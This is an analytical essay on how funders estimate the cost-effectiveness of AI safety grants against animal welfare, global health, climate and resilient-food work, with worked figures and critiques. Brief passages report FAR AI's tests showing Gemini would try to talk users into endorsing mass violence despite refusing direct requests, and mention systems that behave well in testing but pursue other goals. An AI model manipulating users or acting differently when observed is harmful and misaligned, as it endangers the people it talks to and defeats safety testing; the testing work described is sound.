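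The score multiplies the risk a dollar removes by the size of the future, so the risk reduction can't be worked out from the score alone. Years beyond the 500th count for a tenth in the walkthrough, so a score of 1.10 × 10³⁰ means that $1 million adds about 10³¹ expected years of human life. The future would have to contain about 10³⁸ years of life if the AI fund removed one basis point of risk per $1 billion, or 10⁴⁰ if it removed a hundredth of a basis point.

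Either figure is far more than life on Earth alone could provide. If today's population lived here for 500 million years, that would add up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ years of life. Even if $1 million were certain to prevent extinction, a gain of 10³¹ years would require the future to contain more than a trillion times as many years of life. The model evidently assumes that humanity's descendants could spread far into space.

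The split of extinction risk between causes can explain why AI ranks behind biosecurity, but assumptions about the size of the future can't, because they raise or lower the scores of all three catastrophe funds together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accounts for 60% of the total risk and pandemics for 30%, and that each fund removes a fixed share of its own risk. Closing the tenfold gap by changing the split alone would take roughly 90% for AI and 4.5% for pandemics. Some people who work on AI risk would accept that split. Under the upside-sceptical profile, however, raising AI's share would make the AI fund look worse, because its harms would grow along with its benefits.

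Rethink Priorities warns donors on the Cross-Cause Fund's homepage that the split among the three catastrophe funds deserves less confidence than the rest of the allocation, because it depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much risk each danger poses.

The AI fund is also hard to model. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it is a private fund that supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Their work covered research, engineering, communications, advocacy and field-building. A single estimate has to cover all of these, although a technical project and a lobbying campaign could fail or backfire in very different ways. Longview offers its report on those first grants to people considering giving more than $100,000. In a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a Longview staff member said that Longview does use cost-effectiveness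 estimates when it investigates AI projects.

Where a fund can't supply data, Rethink Priorities uses existing research and expert opinion. This takes considerable judgement even for work with a measurable result, such as helping hens. In a comment on the organisation's post about its first grants, Duffy explained that she started from two published estimates for The Humane League. One was 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar. The other was the charity's own figure of 2 hens per dollar, which she multiplied by 6 to 15 because campaigns bring changes forward by some years, then cut by 70% because new spending probably achieves less than past spending. She gave the two estimates equal weight and got 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

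She called the 70% a rough guess. Using 50% or 85% would probably change the estimate by less than a factor of two, and a critic could check the figure by counting hens. An error in the AI fund's estimated chance of backfire could reverse the sign of its score, and there is no comparable way to check that estimate.

One simplification matters more for AI than for the other funds. The returns curve lowers the overall effectiveness of extra money without distinguishing a lower chance of success from a higher chance of backfire. If the curve's multiplier halves the AI fund's benefits and harms together, a positive score stays positive. But if a larger budget mainly pushed money towards riskier projects, the score could turn negative after a few million dollars.

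The model also treats grants as largely independent. Rethink Priorities points out that this is least realistic for AI policy, where several groups lobby the same governments and one group's mistake can damage the others. Health charities working in different countries rarely have that problem.

### The discount on everything else

Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe that cuts short the other funds' benefits, or change the world so much that their current projects stop mattering. At launch, Rethink Priorities allowed for this by reducing its cost-effectiveness estimates for every fund except the AI fund by 40%.

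Chris Leong, a commenter, asked where the 40% came from. Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, replied that he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and then used his own judgement. He would like to replace the figure with one from a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers.

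Davis also said the exact figure made little difference. Raising the discount to 90% would not send much more money to AI, and it would reduce the total for catastrophe funds, because biosecurity and nuclear work would lose value too. This might surprise someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years, since AI should look ten times better by comparison if everything else became ten times less effective.

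Judging by the March scores, Davis's result is plausible if risk-neutral worldviews that value the far future control only a modest share of the budget. A 40% discount lowers Sentinel Bio's risk-neutral score from 1.12 × 10³¹ to 6.7 × 10³⁰, still six times the AI fund's. A 90% discount lowers it to 1.12 × 10³⁰, almost exactly level with AI. After a few steps of diminishing returns, a risk-neutral worldview would then start dividing its money among all three catastrophe funds, and AI would gain a good deal. In the upside-sceptical worldview, AI's score is negative, meaning net harm, so AI wouldn't be worth funding even if malaria nets were ten times less effective.

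A more basic flaw in the discount was that it exempted the AI fund. Rapid progress could make today's alignment research obsolete as easily as it could a cage-free campaign. Leong also argued that biosecurity experts would find it easier than animal campaigners to switch to new problems during a transition to advanced AI. Davis agreed that this was possible and added that some AI catastrophes would involve engineered pandemics, so stockpiling protective equipment could also reduce AI risk. He could imagine separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear work.

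The current methodology allows this by giving each fund a multiplier that can go up as well as down. For example, AI might make it far cheaper to monitor conditions on farms, which would make animal welfare work more effective. The multipliers don't include the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short, which the model now handles separately.

### Where the money went

At launch, the model gave 46% of the budget to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Global health and the three catastrophe funds shared the other 54%.

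Rethink Priorities says animals get a large share because campaigns help huge numbers of them at low cost, and the effects are easier to observe than a change in the probability of extinction. Animal funds don't get all the money because some worldviews give animals little weight or value future people highly, and because the best animal projects run out of room for more money sooner than health projects do.

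Nenadov Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first distribution totaled more than $700,000 and followed the split recommended at the time. If that was still the split from May, animal welfare received about $320,000.

The whole distribution was smaller than one of the model's $2 million steps, but it was split using percentages calculated for $200 million. The best split depends on the size of the budget. In the walkthrough, the risk-neutral donor gives Sentinel Bio 100% of $10 million but only 60% of $100 million. Rethink Priorities argues that each donor to the fund is contributing to one very large donor, and should divide the money as that donor would. This makes sense if the fund grows to about $200 million, or if other donors fill the best opportunities first. Otherwise, the split spreads money more widely than the model's returns curves justify.

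Rethink Priorities aims to distribute donations within eight weeks when a fund has good opportunities ready. It may hold some back when the recommended amount is several times a fund's current budget, or when an update to the model is coming.

### The weight on distant centuries

Clara Torres Latorre, another commenter, suspected that the results would depend on whether a user gave the period after 500 years zero weight or any weight at all. Duffy confirmed that they could. Based on the March scores, the weight on that period would have to fall from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ before the AI fund's distant benefits scored no higher than GiveWell in the risk-neutral worldview. No one's opinion is precise enough to settle on a weight that small, so in practice users who choose 0.1 and 0.000001 get the same ranking, and only those who choose zero get a different one.

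Duffy replied that the fund doesn't rely on a single weight. Five of the 14 launch worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. She added that a very risk-averse donor might avoid some catastrophe funds even with a small weight on the distant future, since the same weight magnifies the damage from a project that raises the risk.

Including several worldviews keeps one number from determining the whole budget, at least when each worldview controls its own share. But the allocation then depends heavily on the 30%, which is no easier to justify than the weight was. Under the method that averages scores, even a small credence in a worldview that counts the far future can determine where the money goes. The new wash-out factor doesn't change this much, because a worldview in which 99% of distant effects wash out still gives the AI fund a score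 of around 10²⁸. The cluelessness factor can have a larger effect, because it can be set to zero in a worldview that treats distant effects as unknowable.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked why the model counted effects more than 500 years away but ignored the effects of animal campaigns on ants and termites in the soil, which are also very uncertain. Duffy replied that researchers already had methods for modelling extinction and that people at least broadly agreed that human extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knew whether the effects on soil animals were good or bad overall.

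Her answer works better for biosecurity than for AI. People can agree that extinction is bad and still disagree about whether a particular AI grant makes it less likely. The AI fund has at least 0.96 units of expected harm for every unit of expected good, so the direction of its effect is almost completely uncertain.

### Assuming that the danger passes

Duffy also acknowledged that the model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis. She described its omission of futures where the risk stays constant or repeatedly rises and falls as a weakness. The team chose the hypothesis partly because it made the mathematics manageable, and partly to fairly represent the field of catastrophic risk, where the hypothesis is common.

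Fairness to a field is a questionable reason for choosing an assumption when the model compares that field with others. GiveWell can't choose the assumption most favorable to malaria nets. Still, correcting this would change the ranking less than it might seem. If there were only a 1% chance that the danger passes, the catastrophe funds' risk-neutral scores would fall to roughly a hundredth of what they are now, which is still far above GiveWell's. The order among the three funds would stay the same because the correction applies to all of them. The correction would matter only to a donor who was almost certain that the danger never passes, or who ignored small probabilities.

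Duffy suggested including other paths for the risk and applying a discount like David Bernard's, which gives less weight to forecasts of the more distant future. The millionth year would then no longer have the same weight as the 501st. Rethink Priorities has been preparing a sensitivity analysis since the launch, and its FAQ still describes the analysis as forthcoming.

### Who chose the numbers

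Nick Laing, another commenter, praised the work but argued that in a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices, even excellent researchers could lean towards conclusions they already favoured. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work. According to Claude, half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health.

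Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Rethink Priorities' global health staff had commented on the assumptions. Davis said he had heard complaints of bias from supporters of all three causes, though he accepted that this didn't prove any of them wrong. He asked critics to identify the numbers they disagreed with, since Rethink Priorities had published them.

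Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, which together run five of the eight funds in the model. It says it takes no part in their grant decisions.

Asking for specific criticisms is reasonable, and the animal weights are an obvious place to start because anyone can see which way a higher weight pushes the result. The AI inputs are harder to check. Davis argued that bias was less likely because the effects of some inputs were hard to predict, so a researcher wouldn't know which way to push them. That unpredictability also makes honest mistakes hard to find. The AI fund's risk-neutral score is a very large positive number, but a reader who looks only at the score can't tell that it is the relatively small difference between two much larger numbers.

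Laing mentioned in passing that people still disagree about whether those working on AI risk have done good or harm so far. If their work has done even slightly more harm relative to its benefits than assumed in the March data, the AI fund's risk-neutral score becomes negative.

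## Founders Pledge's analyses of AI risk

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, also recommends AI projects, but largely without the kind of estimate Rethink Priorities calculates. It had 1,767 members in 39 countries, according to its *2022 Impact Report*. It recommends charities to them and runs funds, including one for global catastrophic risks.

Founders Pledge's most detailed work on AI is a guide for philanthropists, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Tom Barnes, 2024). It recommends four kinds of work: making the world more resilient, improving governments' capacity, getting the major players to coordinate, and researching technical safety. Founders Pledge chose one organisation for each, including the research group FAR AI for technical safety.

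The summary of Founders Pledge's guide, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, doesn't estimate how likely any of this work is to succeed, how much risk it would remove or how long the benefit would last. The summary of an older report, *Existential risk summary* (last updated in 2019), puts the baseline risk of a global catastrophe this century, from all causes together, at plausibly more than 1 in 100. It recommends an AI research centre at Berkeley, based partly on Open Philanthropy's research, but doesn't estimate how much of the risk the centre could remove.

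### What stands in for an estimate

Much of the case rests on neglectedness, the idea that a dollar goes further where few others are spending. In *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Barnes explained the guide's claim that $250 goes into making AI more capable for every dollar that goes into making it safe. He compared about $100 million from philanthropists in 2023 with about $25 billion invested in generative AI. The ratio leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

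If each doubling of safety spending removes the same amount of risk, an extra dollar reduces risk by k/S, where S is the amount already spent and k is tractability, or how well the work responds to money. Barnes's figures include S, about $100 million, but not k, which a donor needs to know. The $25 billion isn't in the formula, though it may be a reason to expect a higher baseline risk.

S may also be out of date. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. Under the same formula, an extra dollar would then achieve between an eighth and a fifth of what it would with S at $100 million, although some of the difference between the funding estimates probably comes from different definitions.

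Barnes also argued that donors should fund what companies won't. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as an alignment technique, but it made models more useful and easier to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. He thought they were neglecting theoretical work on systems more capable than humans, and on systems that behave well in testing but pursue a different goal once conditions change. His interviewer pointed out that companies lose money when a product misbehaves after release. Barnes accepted that this gives them some incentive, but thought they were still doing too little.

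That argument is about whether someone else would have done the work anyway. It isn't evidence that the work will succeed, and companies may be avoiding some of these problems because they are hard. Founders Pledge's fund hasn't followed this part of the argument. None of its ten grants in 2025 or its five AI grants in the first half of 2026 funds theoretical alignment research.

Leverage over larger budgets is another substitute. Barnes's best historical example is from the 1990s, when philanthropists noticed that the collapse of the Soviet Union might leave nuclear weapons unsecured and helped write the law that Congress passed in response. He thought philanthropists had also helped put AI safety on the British government's agenda before it set up its AI Safety Institute, but admitted that the link was "harder to see".

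Leverage can make a grant look very good before anyone has estimated its effect on risk. If $1 million of advocacy has a 1% chance of redirecting $1 billion of public money, it redirects $10 million on average. That tenfold gain is in dollars, and the advocacy reduces risk only if the government programme does. If the programme makes things worse, leverage increases the harm.

The catastrophic risks fund relies heavily on this kind of reasoning. In Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, it describes its priority as "high-leverage hits-based interventions, often via policy advocacy". Hits-based funders accept that most grants may achieve little as long as a few achieve a great deal. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. Barnes argued that only donors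 are left to fund such talks, because governments would compromise them by paying and companies won't pay.

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists $1.68 million in grants for the year. About $990,000 of this went to seven projects that deal substantially with AI, through diplomacy, journalism, training and policy work. The report calls one of them, a $200,000 grant for talks between American and Chinese experts, "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international conversations about extreme risks, but gives no cost-effectiveness figure for it.

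The fund also took in $8.25 million that year, almost five times what it granted, and had $7.46 million available in early December. A donor at that point was mostly paying for grants the fund had not yet chosen, so even a good estimate for the 2025 grants would have helped that donor only if the later grants were similar.

Founders Pledge relies on judgement rather than an estimate when it assesses individual organisations. Its *FAR AI* cites the group's workshops, its dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists and its influence on research at major AI companies. It calls the group "uniquely promising" without comparing it with another charity. *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* argues that the organisation has unusually broad connections among AI funders. These are sensible reasons to expect competent work, but they don't show whether a project would remove a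 thousandth of the risk or a millionth.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the guide, disputed two of its premises. The guide blames companies for imposing risks on everybody else, but Barnett argued that extinction would kill the developers too, so the deeper problem is that nobody can predict what widespread AI will do. If he is right, a donor should expect more from research and less from regulation than the guide implies. He also rejected the claim that alignment must work on the first try, because he expects many weaker systems to come first. Researchers could then learn from those systems' failures, which would make each project more likely to achieve something. But developers could learn from them too, and might solve the problem without a donor's help.

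### From a grant to a catastrophe avoided

Founders Pledge does publish each step of its calculation when it can count the results. In 2021 it gave $11,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which bought 7,747 nets to protect about 11,156 people in Guinea. Founders Pledge expected malaria among them to fall by 27%, averting 10 deaths. That is $1,100 per death averted, a fifth of GiveWell's average for nets. Because the steps are published, readers can see that the figure probably leaves out the cost of delivering the nets, since it allows only $1.42 per net.

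Its largest AI grant in the first half of 2026 was $500,000 to FAR AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains the reasoning:

1. FAR AI tested whether Google's Gemini would manipulate users. It would try to talk them into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request made directly.
2. After FAR AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.
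3. The European Union's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards that cover manipulation, but lacks the capacity to do the testing.
4. The grant pays for FAR AI to develop tests for the office, whose enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Estimating tractability from this would also require assuming that the office uses the tests, that developers change their models as a result, and that these changes make a catastrophe less likely.

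The drop of more than 50 points is evidence that a developer can respond to a test. But Google made the change voluntarily, and according to Founders Pledge it is the only major developer whose published safety framework formally tracks manipulation. The others may care less about a bad result, so Google's reaction is weaker evidence of what they would do. For the same reason, the grant could matter more for them, since a regulator can compel them to act.

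FAR AI's other funding also complicates the estimate. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports commitments made to the group during 2025, and the $500,000 grant is less than 2% of that total. If FAR AI could have paid for the tests out of those commitments, the grant in effect funded whatever the group would otherwise have cut. If the other funders restricted their money to other work, the tests might not have happened without the grant.

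Invented numbers show how much depends on the missing steps. Suppose the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and a tenth of it involves manipulation. Suppose the grant has a 10% chance of changing how developers behave, and the change removes 1% of the manipulation risk. The expected reduction is

5% × 10% × 10% × 1% = 5 in a million

That is 0.05 basis points for $500,000, or 100 basis points per $1 billion. On Duffy's figures, counting only the next few generations, it would be about ten times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns with the higher moral weights. If each of the last three factors were ten times smaller, the result would be 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, which is less cost-effective than bed nets. Nothing in Founders Pledge's account favours one set of numbers over the other. The calculation also leaves out the risk of backfire, for which the account gives no probability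 either.

### Multipliers need a base

Founders Pledge is more explicit about climate change, where it can at least estimate results in tonnes of greenhouse gas. In 2018 its "optimistic" estimate was that future projects of the Clean Air Task Force, one of its climate grantees, would avoid 31.4 tonnes per dollar. Johannes Ackva, who leads the climate team, later said that the analysis had "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions". His own informed guess for the climate fund, with 95% confidence, was between $0.0001 and $10 per tonne.

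A range that spans a factor of 100,000 is little help in choosing between two grants. Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* uses "impact multipliers", which are estimates of how many times more a dollar achieves because of some feature of the grant. The guide aims for confidence about which options do more good rather than a precise figure for each.

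For an invented example, suppose that lobbying for public research money achieves 10 times as much as paying for emission cuts directly, and that choosing a technology other donors ignore achieves 3 times as much again. A grant with both features scores 30, and a grant that only lobbies scores 10. The first is three times as good however much a direct cut achieves, because that base appears in both scores and cancels:

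(base × 10 × 3) ÷ (base × 10) = 3

This works only if the features are separate. If lobbying achieves so much because other donors ignore the technology, the score of 30 counts the same advantage twice.

The multipliers alone can't be used to compare grants across causes, because each is relative to an ordinary grant in its own cause. If a climate grant is 30 times as good as an ordinary climate grant and an AI grant is 5 times as good as an ordinary AI grant, the AI grant is better only if an ordinary AI grant does more than six times as much good as an ordinary climate grant.

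Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend to outside donors AI safety projects that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its partner foundation. If those marginal grants remove 0.1 basis points of risk per $1 billion, the recommended projects remove 0.2 to 0.5 and slightly outperform bed nets on Duffy's figures. If the marginal grants remove 10 basis points, the recommended projects remove 20 to 50 and are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns. In either case, the multiplier is useful to a donor who has already chosen AI safety, but not to one still choosing between AI safety and cage-free campaigns.

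### Climate work against a bar for existential risk

In *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, Vasco Grilo (2022) converted tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions into existential risk. Grilo put the existential risk from climate change at 0.01%, or one basis point, which is the geometric mean of Toby Ord's figure of 0.1% and the researcher John Halstead's best guess of 0.001%. Under current policies, the world would emit about 3.76 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2020 and 2100. If every tonne contributes equally to the risk, avoiding a trillion tonnes would reduce it by about 0.27 basis points.

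Grilo then turned Ackva's range into a distribution with an average of 2,340 tonnes avoided per dollar, usually rounded to 2,000. Multiplying this by the risk per tonne gives a risk reduction of 0.64 basis points per $1 billion.

The bar for existential risk work was a reduction of 2.17 basis points per $1 billion, which Grilo also expressed in tonnes of emissions avoided. To be worth funding on existential risk grounds alone, a climate charity would have to avoid about 7.94 trillion tonnes per $1 billion, or 7,940 tonnes per dollar. The fund falls short of this bar by a factor of about 3.4.

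The bar is the median of six answers about how much risk reduction a project should deliver for its money. The answers range from 0.05 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. One respondent, Linchuan Zhang, called his own views "very fragile", and the lowest answer comes from a deliberately conservative Open Philanthropy estimate about pandemic research. The answers are guesses about how much risk reduction funders should require for their money, and they don't show whether any AI project meets the bar.

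Grilo also cites two estimates by David Denkenberger for AI safety research once the field has spent $3 billion. Their 5th to 95th percentile ranges are 0.08 to 50 and 0.2 to 100 basis points per $1 billion. Both ranges include the bar and the climate fund's 0.64, so they don't show that AI research does better than climate work.

Changing one of Grilo's inputs at a time gives the following results.

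| Change | Basis points per $1 billion | Share of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 29% |
| Climate risk of 0.1% | 6.4 | 295% |
| Climate risk of 0.001% | 0.064 | 3% |
| Ordinary average of those two risks | 3.2 | 150% |
| Only costs inside Ackva's range | 0.11 | 5% |
| 31.4 tonnes per dollar | 0.009 | 0.4% |

Changing how the two climate risks are averaged is enough to reverse the conclusion. A risk-neutral donor who thinks Ord and Halstead are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, 0.05%, which puts the fund above the bar.

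The estimate of tonnes per dollar errs in the other direction. Its median is only 31.6, and about 84% of the average comes from costs below $0.0001 per tonne, the most optimistic end of Ackva's range. Ackva gave those costs only a few per cent chance, and how far they fall below $0.0001 depends on the shape of the curve Grilo fitted. Grilo suspected that the average was too high because it is about 7,000 times one review's figure for planting forests. Together, these problems make it more likely than not that the fund falls short, but the factor of 3.4 deserves little weight.

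Founders Pledge's staff accepted the conclusion anyway. Ackva replied that climate work is not the best way to reduce existential risk at the margin, and that he tends to steer people away from it when they ask where extra money or staff should go. Matt Lerner, then the research director, said that many members will give only to certain causes. He argued that their climate donations would otherwise go to much less effective climate charities, and that the climate fund also introduces them to a way of thinking that may later interest them in AI risk.

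An adviser to a member who has already chosen climate needs to know only which climate grant is best, and multipliers are well suited to that. But Lerner also insisted that Founders Pledge aims to do the most good regardless of cause, and that it thinks of the climate fund as "better than most things, but not as good as the best things". Members' preferences explain why Founders Pledge offers a climate fund, but not how it would decide whether an undecided member's next $500,000 should pay for AI tests or malaria nets.

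## Models that price a millionth of extinction risk

In its reasoning about the FAR AI grant, Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how much less likely a catastrophe becomes, but other modellers start with that reduction. They estimate the cost of lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a million, or one microprobability. That price replaces most of the steps in an alignment estimate because it already combines the baseline risk, the odds that a project helps or backfires, the size of the effect and the project's cost.

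At $1 million per microprobability, a basis point costs $100 million. Prices in this form are easy to compare, but they don't show the odds of success and backfire, which can matter to a donor with any of the aversions Duffy modelled.

### The three-billionth dollar

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of protecting the long-term future, preparing resilient foods and researching the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, are ones people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. AGI means AI that performs every task at least as well as a person. They chose AGI safety as the comparison because people working on existential risk already treated it as a top priority, so anything that beat it might deserve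 to come first.

The AI half of the model estimates what one extra researcher achieves. With the average value of each input, it goes as follows:

1. One method multiplies a 16% existential risk over the next century by AI's share of it, about 26%. A second method puts the AI risk directly at 8%. The first gets two-thirds of the weight, which makes the baseline risk roughly 5.4%.
2. About 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems exist. Doubling the total amount of work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios.
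3. Spread over 500 additional researchers, that is 0.006% of the risk each. Because returns diminish, the first of them achieves about 1.4 times the average.
4. Adding one researcher now leads to 2.3 additional researchers in the end.
5. A researcher's career costs $6 million.

Multiplying these averages implies that funding one career removes about 11 microprobabilities, at roughly $560,000 each. The median price is higher, at about $2.5 million. Most of the gap comes from the second step, where the range for a doubling runs from 0.1% to 10%. That distribution is skewed, with a median of 1% and an average close to 3%. The price for a risk-neutral donor is therefore well below the median.

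Both figures are the price of the next microprobability after the field has spent $3 billion, the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. The model's 5th to 95th percentile range for that price is $100,000 to $50 million.

The structure comes from unpublished work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues had already adapted it once, in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021). They raised the cost of a researcher, removed one method of calculation and switched from the average researcher to the marginal one. Together, these changes made AGI safety look about twice as cost-effective. The midpoint of their range, on a logarithmic scale, was about $5 million per microprobability, compared with $2.2 million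 in the paper a year later. Neither paper cites evidence for the 3%, which affects the price more than any other number.

The AI half of the model also leaves out the possibility that alignment work backfires, since every value in the range for a doubling is positive. The food half does include a small deduction for moral hazard, in case a backup food supply makes governments less afraid of nuclear war.

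That omission favours AI, but the modellers' own interests were mainly in food research. All four were associated with research on resilient foods, the work of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), though two had also published on AGI safety. One version of their food model uses a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers. A quarter replied, including two of the modellers. The other version uses Anders Sandberg's estimates.

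Both versions rated resilient foods as more cost-effective than AGI safety. The hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does 6 times as much good as the three-billionth dollar spent on AGI safety in the survey version, and 3 times as much in Sandberg's. For the next dollar at the time, when the world had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing such foods, the ratios were 400 and 100, respectively.

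These ratios reflect funding levels more than differences between the two problems. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. On that assumption, the hundred-millionth dollar for AGI safety did 30 times as much good as the three-billionth. With $100 million spent on each, AGI safety would therefore be 5 times as cost-effective as resilient foods in the survey version and 10 times in Sandberg's. In a forum draft of the 2021 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

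An outside estimate made at Rethink Priorities was much less favourable to resilient foods, at about $2.6 million per microprobability for a project to demonstrate rapid food production, with a very wide range. In the survey version of the paper, the average cost per microprobability over the first $100 million is between $500 and $500,000. If the outside figure is right, resilient foods and AGI safety cost about the same per microprobability.

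### A price from language models

Impact List is a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations are expected to do. *Introducing Impact List* (Olds, 2026) explains that, for donations that change the probability of some event, the site bases its estimate on the cost per microprobability (a one-in-a-million change in that probability), the share of the population affected, the change in each person's welfare per year and how many years the effect lasts. It measures the result in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health, and counts 80 QALYs as one life saved.

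The site estimates that reducing existential risk from AI by one in a million (a microprobability) costs about $1.2 million, which it converts to $137 per life. By this estimate, AI is the most cost-effective of the site's 28 causes.

The conversion counts each microprobability as about 8,800 lives, or 700,000 QALYs. At that rate, preventing an otherwise certain extinction would be worth 85 healthy years for each of the 8.2 billion people alive today, about twice what the average person has left. The total makes sense only if it includes people born during the site's default horizon of 100 years. Leaving them out would roughly double the price per life, and AI work would still be far cheaper than malaria nets. AI work costs $1.71 per QALY, against Duffy's figure of about $52 per DALY for nets, so the price of a microprobability would have to rise to around $36 million for the two to be equally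 cost-effective. That price is high but within the range in the resilient-foods paper.

The announcement doesn't show how the $1.2 million was calculated. Each cause has a page on the site that sets out its assumptions, but Olds explains that the estimates come mostly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's language models. He asked the models to synthesise existing research and then questioned them. Users can edit every number, but they can't see the prompts that produced the defaults. Olds calls the process opaque and considers getting people to trust it the site's most important obstacle. When he showed an early demo, he told readers not to take the ratings very seriously because he had done only "very shallow research using LLMs".

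A later exchange illustrates how such a price is set. A commenter from ALLFED complained that the site had classed the charity as disaster relief, and Olds had two models estimate its effect on long-term risk. The models started from an outside estimate made at Rethink Priorities and tripled the price in a single adjustment, on the grounds that the estimate described a large hypothetical project rather than a marginal donation. The commenter replied that ALLFED had received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than the average one. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first raises the price and the second lowers it.

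Olds has a stake in the AI figure too. He says he is working on several projects to reduce existential risk from AI. In the version of *Introducing Impact List* written for LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI, he pointed out that AI safety would probably get more money if the site became popular and AI stayed on top. The default price of $1.2 million could still be right, but it isn't a neutral outsider's estimate.

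The ALLFED commenter thought $1.2 million agreed well with the $2.5 million median from the papers. It does, but the agreement is weak evidence for either number. The papers' estimates span a factor of 500, so almost any price a modeller would propose falls within their range. The two figures may also not be independent, since the language models drew on existing research by the same small community.

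The site also uses the same price for every donation, however much funding the field already has. At a constant $1.2 million per millionth of extinction risk, $60 billion would eliminate a 5% risk, which nobody seems to believe. Olds lists the failure to separate average from marginal effectiveness among the site's limitations.

### What people said they would pay

Funders need a benchmark to judge whether a project's price is good. In 2021 Linchuan Zhang asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum how much they would pay to remove a 0.01% chance (one basis point) of existential catastrophe. One proposed answer was to fund projects that reliably remove a basis point for about $100 million, or $1 million for each one-in-a-million chance. Zhang suggested a range that went up to $1 billion per basis point. Researchers at Rethink Priorities have used a rough median of $500 million, close to the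 bar that Grilo used for Founders Pledge's climate fund. At the other extreme, a commenter who wanted AI development slowed down thought that work to slow it might remove a basis point for $1 million.

One respondent estimated the cost of reducing extinction risk by a basis point without using any evidence about risk. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had said he would expect the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. The respondent took $4,250 as the cost of saving a life through global health work. In a world of 8 billion people, a basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and preventing that many deaths through health charities would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by Todd's 10 and 100 gives $340 million and $34 million per basis point.

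The respondent said this was the wrong way to do it. If a modeller later enters $34 million to $340 million per basis point in a cross-cause model and compares the output with GiveWell's charities, risk reduction will look 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, because the range was derived from that assumption.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* has a similar problem. It used $100 million to $1 billion per basis point to calculate a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life. A commenter pointed out that the per-basis-point figures, like Grilo's bar, were a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay. The commenter also suspected that the proposal already included the value of future generations, which the post was trying to leave out.

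Benchmarks can gain authority as people repeat them. SoGive, a charity evaluator, tentatively suggested using the median of the forum's answers as its own threshold. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ten ways of setting such a threshold. On whether to copy other funders, it concludes "Not really." It favors estimating intermediate outputs and using thresholds as sanity checks.

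### What each doubling buys

Any single price applies only at a particular level of spending. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000, so the next person adds less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk.

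Call that share k, the risk R and the total spent so far x. The next doubling costs x dollars and removes kR, so the average dollar in it removes kR/x. The earliest dollars in the doubling do more than the later ones, and the next dollar removes about

kR ÷ (x ln 2)

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, that is 1.44 times the average, which is where the 1.4 in the resilient-foods paper comes from. (The formula is an approximation that works when k is small.)

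In 2026, a university student built a calculator to value careers in AI safety. It uses 5% for k, after a forum commenter suggested 5% to 10%. The student was less confident in this input than in any other and knew of no measurement of it. The table applies both percentages to a baseline risk of 5%.

| Total spending | Price per microprobability if a doubling removes 5% | If it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
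| $500 million | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| $3 billion | $830,000 | $420,000 |
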